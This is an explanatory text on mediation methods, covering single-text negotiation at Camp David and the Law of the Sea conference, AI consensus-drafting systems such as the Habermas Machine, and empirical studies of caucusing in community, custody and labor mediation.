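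### A single text for 150 governments

Three years before Camp David, the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea had tried the method with a much larger group. The conference opened in 1973 and brought together about 150 governments to decide who controlled fishing grounds, offshore oil, shipping lanes and the minerals of the deep ocean floor. After meeting in Caracas in the summer of 1974, delegates had many national proposals and a working paper with alternative versions of the same articles.

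In Geneva in 1975, the conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairmen of its three main committees to each write the part of a single negotiating text that covered his committee's subjects. They distributed the text on the last day of the session, so governments had months to study it before they had to respond. Amerasinghe stressed that it was a basis for negotiation and committed nobody. The chairmen revised it in 1976 and combined the parts into one text of 303 articles in 1977. Several more revisions followed.

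Delegates treated the convention as a package, so no part was final until they had agreed on all of it. Coastal states would get territorial seas 12 nautical miles wide and control of resources out to 200. Naval powers would keep the right to sail through straits that the wider territorial seas would otherwise close to them. Developing countries would get an international authority to manage mining of the deep seabed. The delegates had also agreed not to vote on substance until they had exhausted every effort at consensus.

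The package nearly stayed together, but after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, his administration reopened the seabed rules. It objected to provisions that would make mining companies share technology, limit their production and allow later amendments to bind the United States without its consent. When it didn't get enough changes, it asked for a vote. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it.

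In 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone for the United States and announced that it would follow the navigation rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States thus took the parts it had wanted without accepting the seabed mining rules it was supposed to accept in exchange. A package deal works only if the parties can't get what they want from it some other way. Governments substantially rewrote the seabed rules in 1994 to meet the industrial countries' objections, and most of those countries then joined, though the United States still has not.

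### Why changing one clause at a time fails

A two-clause example shows why parties bargain over packages. Suppose party A is the veterans' association and party B is the residents who want the cross gone. Clause x puts a stone with the names of the dead on the courthouse lawn and pays for a yearly ceremony there with a chaplain. Clause y moves the cross to the churchyard. Clause x is worth +4 to A and −2 to B, and clause y is worth −2 to A and +4 to B. Having no agreement is worth 0 to both.

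| Draft contains | Value to A | Value to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither clause | 0 | 0 |
| x only | +4 | −2 |
| y only | −2 | +4 |
| Both clauses | +2 | +2 |

Suppose the draft starts empty and each party can veto any change that makes it worse off. If the mediator adds clauses x and y separately, B vetoes x and A vetoes y, so both parties stay at 0. Adding both clauses at once gives each party a gain of 2, so neither has a reason to object.

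Now suppose the first draft already contains x. Adding y would lower A's score by 2 points and deleting x would lower it by 4, so A blocks both changes. Proposing a package doesn't help either, because every other draft in the table is worse for A. A can therefore keep the advantage the first draft gives it by objecting to every revision.

Fisher's procedure gives B some protection. The parties criticise drafts but don't vote on them, so the mediator can add y even though A complains. When she finally asks for a yes or no, B compares the text with having no agreement and would refuse one worth −2. Only the draft with both clauses is better than no agreement for both parties. But suppose B expects to lose 3 points to legal fees and bad feeling if the negotiation fails. It would then accept a text with only x, and end up 4 points worse off than under the balanced draft.

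The arithmetic works only if a gain on one clause can compensate for a loss on another. If some of the veterans consider the cross's place on the lawn sacred, no stone or ceremony will make up for y, and no package exists for the mediator to find.

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, analysed single-text mediation in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). He plotted each draft on a graph, with its value to each party on a separate axis. The mediator looks for revisions that are better for both parties and stops at the frontier, where one can gain only if the other loses. In the town's example, the empty draft lies inside the frontier because adding both clauses helps everyone. The other three drafts are on the frontier. A mediator who only makes changes that benefit both parties will therefore never move from a draft that contains x alone, however much it favours one side.

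Negotiators who bargain without help often miss agreements that would be much better for both sides. In a classroom exercise described in Bendahmane and McDonald's volume, students played a city and its police union and negotiated over pay, vacations, suspended officers and patrol cars. One pair's contract was better for both the city and the police than another pair's. The students at first thought this must be a mistake. A drafter who has heard what each side cares about most has a better chance of finding such a contract than two negotiators who hide their priorities from each other.

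### Simulations with a hundred clauses

Real agreements have many clauses, and the value of one often depends on another. The veterans would object less to moving the cross if the churchyard gate were open every day. Mark Klein, Peyman Faratin, Hiroki Sayama and Yaneer Bar-Yam studied this problem in 2003 with software agents that bargained over 100 yes-or-no clauses, which allow about 10<sup>30</sup> different contracts. According to *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016), the researchers gave each agent a table showing how pairs of clauses affected each other's value.

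*Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) describes a mediator that takes the last contract every agent accepted, changes one clause at random and asks the agents to vote on the result. If any agent rejects it, the mediator goes back to the accepted contract and tries a different change. When time runs out, the last contract that every agent accepted becomes the agreement.

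Agents that accepted only improvements tended to get stuck, like A and B with their empty draft. Klein and his colleagues also tried agents that sometimes accepted a loss, with probability

*P* = *e*<sup>−Δ*u*/τ</sup>

where Δ*u* is the size of the loss and τ is a "temperature" that falls to zero during the negotiation. An agent facing a loss of 2 would accept it 61% of the time when τ is 4, but only 2% of the time when τ is 0.5. Early in the negotiation, two such agents could pass through a bad contract on the way to a good one, and they reached much better agreements for both.

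However, a flexible agent did badly against a stubborn one. In the town's example, B accepts x early on, hoping that y will follow, but A then refuses y, so B has given up 2 points for nothing. Each agent was better off being stubborn whatever the other did, even though two stubborn agents did worse than two flexible ones.

Klein and his colleagues' remedy was to make the mediator flexible instead, so that it would sometimes keep working from a contract that one agent had rejected. Fisher's mediator does something similar whenever she revises a draft without asking permission. In the simulations, the flexible mediator improved the results but gave agents a reason to exaggerate their objections so that it would overrule the other side. The agents were much simpler than people, since they knew exactly what every contract was worth to them and had no pride or supporters to worry about, but people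 would also have this incentive to exaggerate.

### Who gains from the first draft?

Begin objected to far more than Sadat did. Carter writes that he would take a proposal to Sadat for quick approval and then spend hours or days on the same point with the Israelis, sometimes with a thesaurus. In the ADST interview, Lewis called Begin's approach obnoxious and difficult but thought it had worked, because Israel got a somewhat better deal than Egypt. This is one diplomat's judgement, and Egypt did recover all of Sinai. Still, a mediator who revises in response to complaints will tend to reward the party that complains most, unless she also asks the quieter party what it has accepted without complaint.

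The people who write the first draft have an advantage even over persistent critics. Before the summit, American officials spent several days preparing a briefing memo for Carter. When Lewis reread it 25 years later, he was struck by how much of the final language it already contained. Saunders's draft also included the transitional period of up to five years for the West Bank and Gaza that appears in the signed framework. Begin got a phrase and a settlement freeze removed, but he was still bargaining over a plan the Americans had designed.

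Delegates at the Law of the Sea conference eventually put limits on their drafters. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, changed the seabed articles after negotiations on them had ended. The American delegation objected to both the new articles and how he had produced them. The following year the conference decided that no president or chairman could revise the text on his own initiative. Changes had to come out of the negotiations or win widespread and substantial support from the full conference.

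That rule governed revisions, but it couldn't remove the influence of the draft that delegates started from. One way to detect that influence is to start again from a different draft and see whether the parties reach the same agreement. Carter could hardly have asked Begin and Sadat to negotiate for another thirteen days, but an AI system that can write a new draft in seconds could repeat the process from several starting drafts.

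## How does an AI system write a text that opponents will endorse?

The Habermas Machine writes sixteen drafts before anyone in the group sees one. It predicts how each person would rank them and picks the likely favourite.

The Habermas Machine grew out of a system described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which was built using opinions and ratings from 3,211 participants in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those of ordinary language models more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person about 65% of the time. The researchers also secretly left some group members' opinions out of the input. Those members agreed less with the result, so people weren't approving the statements just because they were pleasantly written.

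That system predicted each person's score for each draft and combined the scores with a welfare function, a formula for turning individual scores into one group score. Suppose five people's predicted scores are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 for one draft, and 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6 for another. Averaging the scores favors the first draft (7.6 against 6.8), while using only the lowest score favors the second (6 against 2). In the experiments, the choice of formula made no measurable difference, perhaps because real drafts rarely divided people that sharply.

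Tessler, Bakker and colleagues replaced the scores with rankings in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Averaging scores assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's. It may also reward people who exaggerate their likes or dislikes, as Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 follow-up.

### Sixteen drafts and two elections

Suppose five residents of the town use the Habermas Machine to discuss whether the cross should stay at the courthouse. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private. In the experiments, these opinions averaged 65 words.

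A language model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, reads all five opinions and writes sixteen candidate group statements. Its fine-tuning examples came from discussions of 1,630 questions by 578 groups. The reward model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla, then scores every candidate for each resident. The developers trained it so that the gap between two scores predicts which text the person would choose:

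*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r<sub>a</sub>* − *r<sub>b</sub>*)</sup>)

Here *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>* are the scores of drafts *a* and *b*. If the scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of the resident picking each draft. If *a* scores one point higher, the chance of her picking *a* rises to 73%. The system ranks the sixteen candidates by score for each resident, which gives it five predicted ballots.

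The system counts the ballots with the Schulze method, which compares the candidate drafts two at a time. This prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five residents want to move the cross, and three drafts propose this in nearly identical words. If everyone voted only for a favourite, those drafts might get one vote each, and a draft that leaves the cross in place could win with two. In head-to-head comparisons, each of the three drafts beats it by 3 to 2. If the comparisons form a circle, with *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *c* beating *a*, the method compares chains of victories by the narrowest win in each.

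In the main experiments, the software ran this process several times, and participants then rated and ranked the winning texts themselves. The Schulze method picked the group's favourite from those rankings. Each participant wrote a private critique of it, and the model used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write new candidates. After another simulated election and another real vote, participants chose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the texts.

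Tessler and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. According to the 2026 follow-up, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Choosing well among drafts therefore seems to have mattered more than special skill in writing them, so the accuracy of the predictions is important.

Other researchers have measured how well language models predict individual people's views. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* found that its software inferred people's preferences in a roommate dispute with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, and a language model predicted how much each of 90 previously interviewed people would support the draft. It matched 82% of the positions those people had reported before their interviews.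 However, the interviews covered the same two policies, and predicting reactions to a newly worded compromise is probably harder.

### Against human mediators

The 2024 study involved 5,734 UK participants. For one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. Each group compared a statement by its mediator with one by the Habermas Machine. The mediators had received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever their group preferred theirs.

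Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human's 105, but the AI's advantage in endorsement remained after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

A group of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions also judged the texts. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to push the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistical difference, however, in how fairly the texts summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The one-page summary published with the article lists "perceived fairness" among the AI's advantages, but the detailed results don't support this.

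The human mediators were ordinary participants who each wrote one statement without receiving critiques. An experienced labor mediator would have asked people questions and returned with a second version. The experiment therefore compared the AI with amateurs at writing a paragraph from other paragraphs, and even the amateurs' statements won 44% of the time.

In three other experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups went through the full procedure with critiques. They preferred the revised statement to the first one in 68%, 64% and 66% of choices. To test whether people favoured the revision only because they saw it last and had worked on it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some that the software generated using the critiques and some that it generated without them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the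 content of the critiques improved the text.

### Moving toward the group

Before and after the session, the researchers also asked participants whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous.

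Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main experiments. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise was about what you'd get if one person switched in one out of every five discussions and nobody else changed sides. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement. Their agreement didn't change, which suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to bring groups together. But the human mediators' statements seem to have had a similar effect to the AI's in rounds where groups preferred the human-written ones, so the cause may be reading a shared text rather than anything specific to the AI. The second measurement came at the end of the session, so it doesn't show whether anyone still held the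 new view a month later.

Participants themselves reported less change in their views. They said they had moved closer to the group in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have preferred the statement only because it was more polished than the opinion they had written in five minutes.

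Some critics doubt that software should steer people toward agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may undermine the free discussion he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, much as the six women in Boston signed a joint essay about abortion.

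### How much the minority counts

To see whose views ended up in the statements, the researchers used a program that converts a text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then worked out the weight *w* that best fitted

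statement = *w* × minority opinion + (1 − *w*) × majority opinion

On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, equal to its share of the group, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. If the majority's opinion sits at 0.8 on an opinion scale and the minority's at 0.2, the critiques would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58. The shift is small, but it fits a simple explanation in which the first draft suits the majority, the minority objects, and the software revises the draft in response.

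The measure is rough. A text's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed with the position. The measure also shows only which way a text leans, not whether it includes the minority's reasons.

Minorities gained influence over the wording but, on balance, lost members. Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 discussions in the main experiments. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers tested whether people had moved toward the majority because they kept reading statements that leaned toward its view, and found no significant relationship.

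### A citizens' assembly

Most participants had signed up through an online research platform. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in the spring of 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears.

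These participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and their groups also became less divided. There was some evidence that people in different groups shifted their views in the same direction on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence of a shift toward encouraging national pride (42% to 57%), raising the minimum wage (77% to 85%) and reaching net zero emissions (75% to 80%). Views on Brexit didn't change.

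When separate groups all move the same way, they may have found the same arguments convincing, or the software may have pushed them in that direction. The researchers checked whether groups moved further toward a position when more of their statements leaned that way relative to the group's median opinion. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model did not explain the shifts. The test can't rule out a modest effect, because the estimate was positive (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07). The shifts didn't all favour one side of politics. They included greater openness to asylum seekers and more national pride, which usually appeal to different voters.

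### Did vague wording win people over?

At Camp David, the negotiators made wording more abstract when they couldn't agree on specifics. The Habermas Machine might have won endorsements the same way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on the machine's statements about eight political topics.

They defined a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit in particular cases. If *x* is the share of raters who think it permits a case, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when all raters agree, 0.64 when they split 80 to 20, and 1 when they split evenly. A text's ambiguity is its average disagreement over many cases. The sentence about a courthouse where every resident feels welcome would score high, because readers would disagree about whether it permits the cross.

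Among groups that included both supporters and opponents of a position, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" or neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents, which makes it less likely that the Habermas Machine got its endorsements through vague wording.

However, the raters in this analysis were language models. When Dong and colleagues compared such simulated raters with real people on university speech policies, the two sets of ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48. The participants also had no reason to want vague wording, unlike Begin and Sadat, who each had to defend a text at home.

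### Compared with the single-text procedure

Tessler and colleagues call their system a "caucus mediator" because it deals with each participant privately. Its cycle of drafting, criticism and redrafting closely resembles Fisher's, but the two end very differently.

| Feature | Fisher's single text | Habermas Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the drafter starts with | Conversations about each party's interests | One short written opinion from each person |
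| First version | One rough draft | Sixteen candidates in each run |
| Who selects the text | The mediator | A simulated election, then a vote by the participants |
| Criticism | Repeated, with a chance to ask why | One private written critique |
| Revisions | As many as the mediator finds useful | One |
| Last question | Yes or no to the whole text | Which of two texts do you prefer? |
| If one side refuses | No agreement | The top-ranked text is still the group's statement |
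| What acceptance costs | Whatever the text requires | Nothing |

Nobody can veto a statement from the Habermas Machine. In the earlier two-clause example, the draft that only adds a memorial stone and a ceremony suits the veterans best and leaves their opponents worse off. If three veterans and two opponents ranked the possible drafts, that one would win every comparison by 3 to 2. Under Fisher's procedure, the opponents would reject it and the mediator would have to keep working. The experiments can't show how often a winning draft would be rejected this way, because participants never had the option of ending with no statement.

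The software has an advantage in searching for a text because it writes each candidate as a whole and could include both clauses at once. It also depends less on a single first draft. But all sixteen candidates come from the same model, so they may share assumptions that an election among them can't remove.

Participants had little reason to misrepresent their views. Begin gained by objecting to nearly everything, and the increase in the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that objections influence the Habermas Machine too. If its text decided where the cross went, residents would soon learn to write critiques harsher than their real opinions. The researchers had also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The system doesn't check facts, so a false claim about who paid for the cross could pass from a resident's opinion into the group's statement.

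It is also unclear how the method would work for a whole town. The experiments used groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 follow-up that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and treating each table as a participant in a further round. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, but the researchers have not yet tested the idea.

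### Newer models

Tessler and colleagues collected their data between January and August 2023, and language models now write far better than Chinchilla did. A current model would probably beat lay mediators by more than 56% to 44%, though no one seems to have repeated that comparison with people on a large scale. Good general writing may not be enough, since in 2024 the small, fine-tuned system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that worked from written instructions.

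*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the Habermas Machine with Gemma 2, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Generating more candidate statements didn't clearly help. On an automatic measure where lower is better, the system scored 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with twenty and 15.55 with fifty. This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that the simulated election accounted for most of the system's success, because an election with one candidate involves no choice. But language models judged these texts, and the rebuilt system may have been worse at predicting rankings than a reward model trained on thousands of real ones.

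### Compromises between two sides

A group statement expresses what people already share or come to share, while in a compromise each side accepts something it wouldn't have chosen. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a household that can't agree on dinner. Everyone may agree to have meat, but if some want beef and others lamb, they could compromise on the chicken already in the fridge.

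Researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, pairs of views about public places. In one pair, a resident praised the close ties in her neighbourhood, and another person wanted cameras and more security in a park where people used drugs. One proposed compromise was for volunteers to run evening activities in the park, so that families would fill it and discourage trouble.

When given a simple instruction, Claude often wrote proposals that addressed only one view. Results were better when a second model scored how closely each proposal matched the feelings and concerns in each view, and Claude used the scores to revise it. The researchers called a proposal neutral when its two scores were close.

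Fifty people then rated proposals from the viewpoint of an assigned side. Each time, they saw five options, two of which came from the method with feedback. Those two were the favourites in 37% and 40% of cases, while the proposal from a simple instruction was the favourite in only 5%. The combined 77% is clearly above the 40% that two options out of five would get by chance.

A small gap between scores doesn't guarantee a good compromise. A proposal that scores 0.2 for both sides is perfectly neutral but probably useless, and both sides would be much better off with a less neutral one that scores 0.8 and 0.7. The study also tested an easy kind of conflict, since someone who likes the neighbours and someone who wants better security can both get what they want. The raters were only playing a role. Bhattacharyya and colleagues hope to try ethical and policy disagreements next, where a resident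 may regard the compromise itself as a betrayal.

### Delegates that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, read and vote. *Habermolt* describes a public website where an AI agent does these things for its user. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a group statement, and ranks other agents' proposed statements. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement, and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or edits a contribution. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

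The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions, so some of the views may have come from the language model rather than the users.

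People can correct their agent at any time, and the site emails them each week about something the agent has done. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Perhaps the other 83 were satisfied, but many may never have checked on their agents.

Agents may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) modelled agents on real people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agents were unanimous in 86% of groups with one language model and 96% with another. The human groups were unanimous in 24% of cases, or 52% counting only people who submitted a final answer. A dispute about a cross, unlike a logic puzzle, has no correct solution, but a town that relied on such agents could still easily believe that its residents were closer to agreement than they are.

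*Habermolt* also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' opinions and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method did best on representation, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. A single instruction to write something specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. *Habermolt* concludes that there is a trade-off between the two qualities, because naming a deadline or a responsible official gives people something to reject.

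The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the judge. One judge rated the specific statement as more representative of the agents than a standard statement in only 26% of comparisons, while the other did so in 87%, nearly as high as the rate for the site's own method. With only ten discussions and no human judges, the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

### A final yes or no

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested Fisher's final yes-or-no question with an AI drafter. In January 2026, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address, and each person's bonus depended on how good the final deal was for them. In half of the experiment, an AI system then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and wrote a new deal, which replaced theirs only if both accepted it.

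Both the buyer and the seller accepted the AI's proposal in 87% of cases. These pairs also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who had no AI. The proposals rarely changed the price. They mostly added other terms that buyers and sellers almost never included on their own.

This is better evidence about agreements than a rating of a paragraph, because each person could refuse and had some money at stake. But refusing was safe, since the original deal would stand. The town has no such deal to fall back on, and its residents want opposite things from the most important clause. The buyer and seller also privately told the AI things they had not told each other. A human mediator would try to get the same kind of disclosure in a caucus.

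## What do private meetings with each side gain and cost?

Suppose the veterans' association would agree to move the cross to the churchyard as long as the names of the dead stay on the lawn. It won't say so in front of the residents who want the cross gone, because they might treat the move as settled and start arguing about the names. In a private meeting, or caucus, it can tell the mediator. She can ask those residents what they would think of a stone with the names on it, without saying whose idea it was, so the association has conceded nothing if they hate it.

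### When the other side leaves the room

Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, explain why private meetings might help. People have less cause to be angry or defensive when their opponent is out of the room, and they can reveal priorities that the opponent might exploit. The mediator can sympathise with one party, or press it to give way, without looking biased to the other. Each party also finds it harder to dodge a request for ideas, since in a joint session it may assume that the mediator is talking to the other one. If one party is much weaker, the mediator can encourage it to hold out for better terms without annoying the stronger one.

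The same privacy helps a party that wants to mislead the mediator. If the veterans tell her that the lawyer who wrote to the council has lost every similar case, nobody in the room will correct them. A forceful party may also win her over. The other residents, waiting in the corridor with their friends, may talk themselves into a harder line. And if she calls a caucus too early, she may interrupt two groups that were starting to solve the problem together.

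Welton and colleagues tested some of these ideas at a dispute centre in Buffalo, New York, where trained volunteers mediated quarrels between neighbours, relatives, co-workers and former lovers. Two observers sat in on 51 hearings and coded what each person did in every turn of speech. Two hearings ran too long for the recorder's memory. Mediators held caucuses in 32 of the other 49, and about a third of the talk in those 32 took place in private.

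| Behaviour, per 100 turns | Joint session | Caucus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party swears or shows anger | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Party asks a hostile question | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Party attacks the other's character | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Party praises itself | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Party offers a new idea | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Mediator asks for a new idea | 7.4 | 12.1 |

In private meetings, people shouted less and made more suggestions than in joint sessions, but they also disparaged their opponents and praised themselves about twice as often. In the last third of a hearing, they gave the mediator information in 54% of their turns in private and 33% in joint sessions. The observers coded a party's bottom line and a story about a broken fence the same way, so some of the extra information may not have been useful.

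Mediators were also less even-handed in private. In joint sessions they spoke well of both parties' positions about equally often. In private meetings they spoke well of the complainant's position in 1.4% of their turns and the respondent's in 0.45%, and they favoured the complainant whichever party was in the room. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06), but it shows why a party might worry about what the mediator says in its absence. The mediators may have sympathised with the apparent victim, or the complainants may have had better cases. The mediators may also have been trying to offset the respondent's advantage, since the respondent usually benefits if nothing changes.

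Welton and colleagues found that volunteer mediators urged people to agree, and threatened to end the hearing, somewhat more often in joint sessions than in private meetings. They suggest that a private threat might damage a mediator's relationship with someone who thought they were the only one receiving it.

The researchers tested 36 kinds of behaviour, so a few differences could have arisen by chance. They also couldn't tell whether caucuses led to better agreements, because many participants refused to fill in questionnaires or were hard to find months later.

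### Do caucuses produce more settlements?

An American Bar Association group of mediators, lawyers and researchers collected 47 studies from four decades for its *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (2017), written mainly by Wissler. The studies covered lawsuits, divorces, union contracts, neighbourhood quarrels and some simulated disputes. For each study, the group recorded whether a mediator's action was associated with more settlement, less settlement or no difference, and did the same for how the parties and their lawyers felt afterwards.

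In labor disputes, private meetings between a mediator and one side, called caucuses, were associated with more settlement. Two studies found this for cases where the mediator met the parties both separately and together, and a third found it for union negotiators but not for management. Caucuses made no difference to settlement in construction, community, small-claims or custody disputes. In most studies that looked at relationships or the parties' opinions of the process, caucuses had no effect on them or made them worse.

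The review weighted every study equally, regardless of rigor, and the original researchers rarely reported effect sizes. It is therefore a fair guide to the direction of the evidence but a poor one to its strength.

Labor negotiators may benefit more from private meetings because they bargain for a living and expect the mediator to shuttle between rooms. Wissler notes that the same action might help where people expect it and harm where they don't. Labor negotiators also tend to have a bottom line. If a mediator learns privately that the union would take 3.5% and the employer would pay 4%, she knows a deal is possible. Like a union and an employer, the town's two groups answer to supporters, but a private talk with someone who believes on principle that the cross must stay may not reveal any number to work with.

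### Parents and small claims in Maryland

Maryland's judges must send contested custody cases to mediation, except where there is abuse. The Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation* describes a study of 135 of these cases in three counties, with 270 participants. Observers sat in on the sessions and used a list of 35 behaviours to track what people did. Participants answered many of the same questions before and after mediation, so the researchers could measure how their attitudes changed.

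The more of the session parents spent in caucus, the more likely they were to say that the mediator respected them and didn't take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation, less confident that they could work with the other parent, and less likely to believe that there was a range of possible solutions. A program that relied on parents' ratings of its mediators would have judged caucuses a success.

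Wissler found that time in caucus made no difference to whether parents reached an agreement, how many hostile motions they later filed, or the attitudes researchers measured six months later. The damage may have faded by then, or half a year of sharing the care of their children may have mattered more than an hour or two of mediation.

Another Maryland study, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), covered 116 cases and 269 participants in the state's lower courts, mostly in contract disputes. The participants had come for a trial and agreed to try mediation or a settlement conference first. Sessions lasted 53 minutes on average, with 8% of that time spent in caucus, though the share reached 71% in some cases.

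In these mediations, people who spent more of the session in private meetings with the mediator were more likely to feel that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the outcome. They were less satisfied and felt more powerless. They were no more likely to reach an agreement, and they were more likely to be back in court within a year for an enforcement action, which usually means somebody hasn't paid or done what they were supposed to.

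It is unclear whether caucuses produce agreements that people don't keep. Only 57 of the 116 cases ended in an agreement, and the rest went back to the judge, so some of the returns to court may have been about rulings. The follow-up data also covered only 114 of the 269 participants, and those who had felt listened to were easier to reach.

The two studies therefore differ on how caucuses affect opinions of the mediator, but relations between the parties seem to have suffered in both. One possible explanation for the difference is that a parent in a bitter separation is relieved to be heard alone, while someone arguing over an unpaid bill mostly sees the mediator as a stranger carrying offers back and forth.

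### Meeting people before the mediation

A mediator can also meet privately with each party before they all meet. Swaab and Brett (2007), in *Caucus with Care*, studied this in 1,381 labor and family mediations in the Netherlands, using questionnaires that mediators filled in as soon as each case ended. When mediators held these meetings, the parties were more likely to settle and were on better personal terms afterwards.

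Mediators who used private meetings to build trust got more settlements and less conflict. Those who used them to get a party to accept a proposal got no more settlements, and the parties came to see their goals as more opposed. Wissler describes a later study of employment disputes in which promoting a proposal in advance made settlement less likely.

Caucuses during the mediation did less well. In the Dutch cases, they had no effect on settlement, whatever the mediator used them for. Overall, they were associated with more personal conflict afterwards, although personal conflict fell in the family cases while conflict rose in the labor cases.

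The mediators reported all these outcomes themselves, and they may have been inclined to think that a party they had got to know was now less hostile. Still, the results suggest that the town's mediator should visit each group early and ask what the cross means to them before showing them her draft.

### Why caucuses may look worse than they are

Mediators don't hold caucuses at random. In Buffalo, the hearings that included one had started badly. In the first third of those hearings, the parties argued for their own positions twice as often as parties in hearings without a caucus, and offered a quarter as many new ideas.

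This alone could make caucuses look harmful. Imagine 100 hostile disputes, of which 40% settle whatever the mediator does, and 100 calm ones, of which 80% settle. Mediators hold caucuses in 80 of the hostile disputes and 20 of the calm ones:

| | Hostile disputes settled | Calm disputes settled | Total settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a caucus | 32 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 48 of 100 |
| Without a caucus | 8 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 72 of 100 |

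Caucuses have no effect on settlement in this example, but they appear to reduce the settlement rate by 24 percentage points. Even if each caucus raised the chance of settlement by 10 points, only 58% of cases with caucuses would settle, compared with 72% of cases without them.

The bias can also favor caucuses. If labor mediators start holding them once they sense that a deal is close, caucuses will appear to produce settlements that would have happened anyway.

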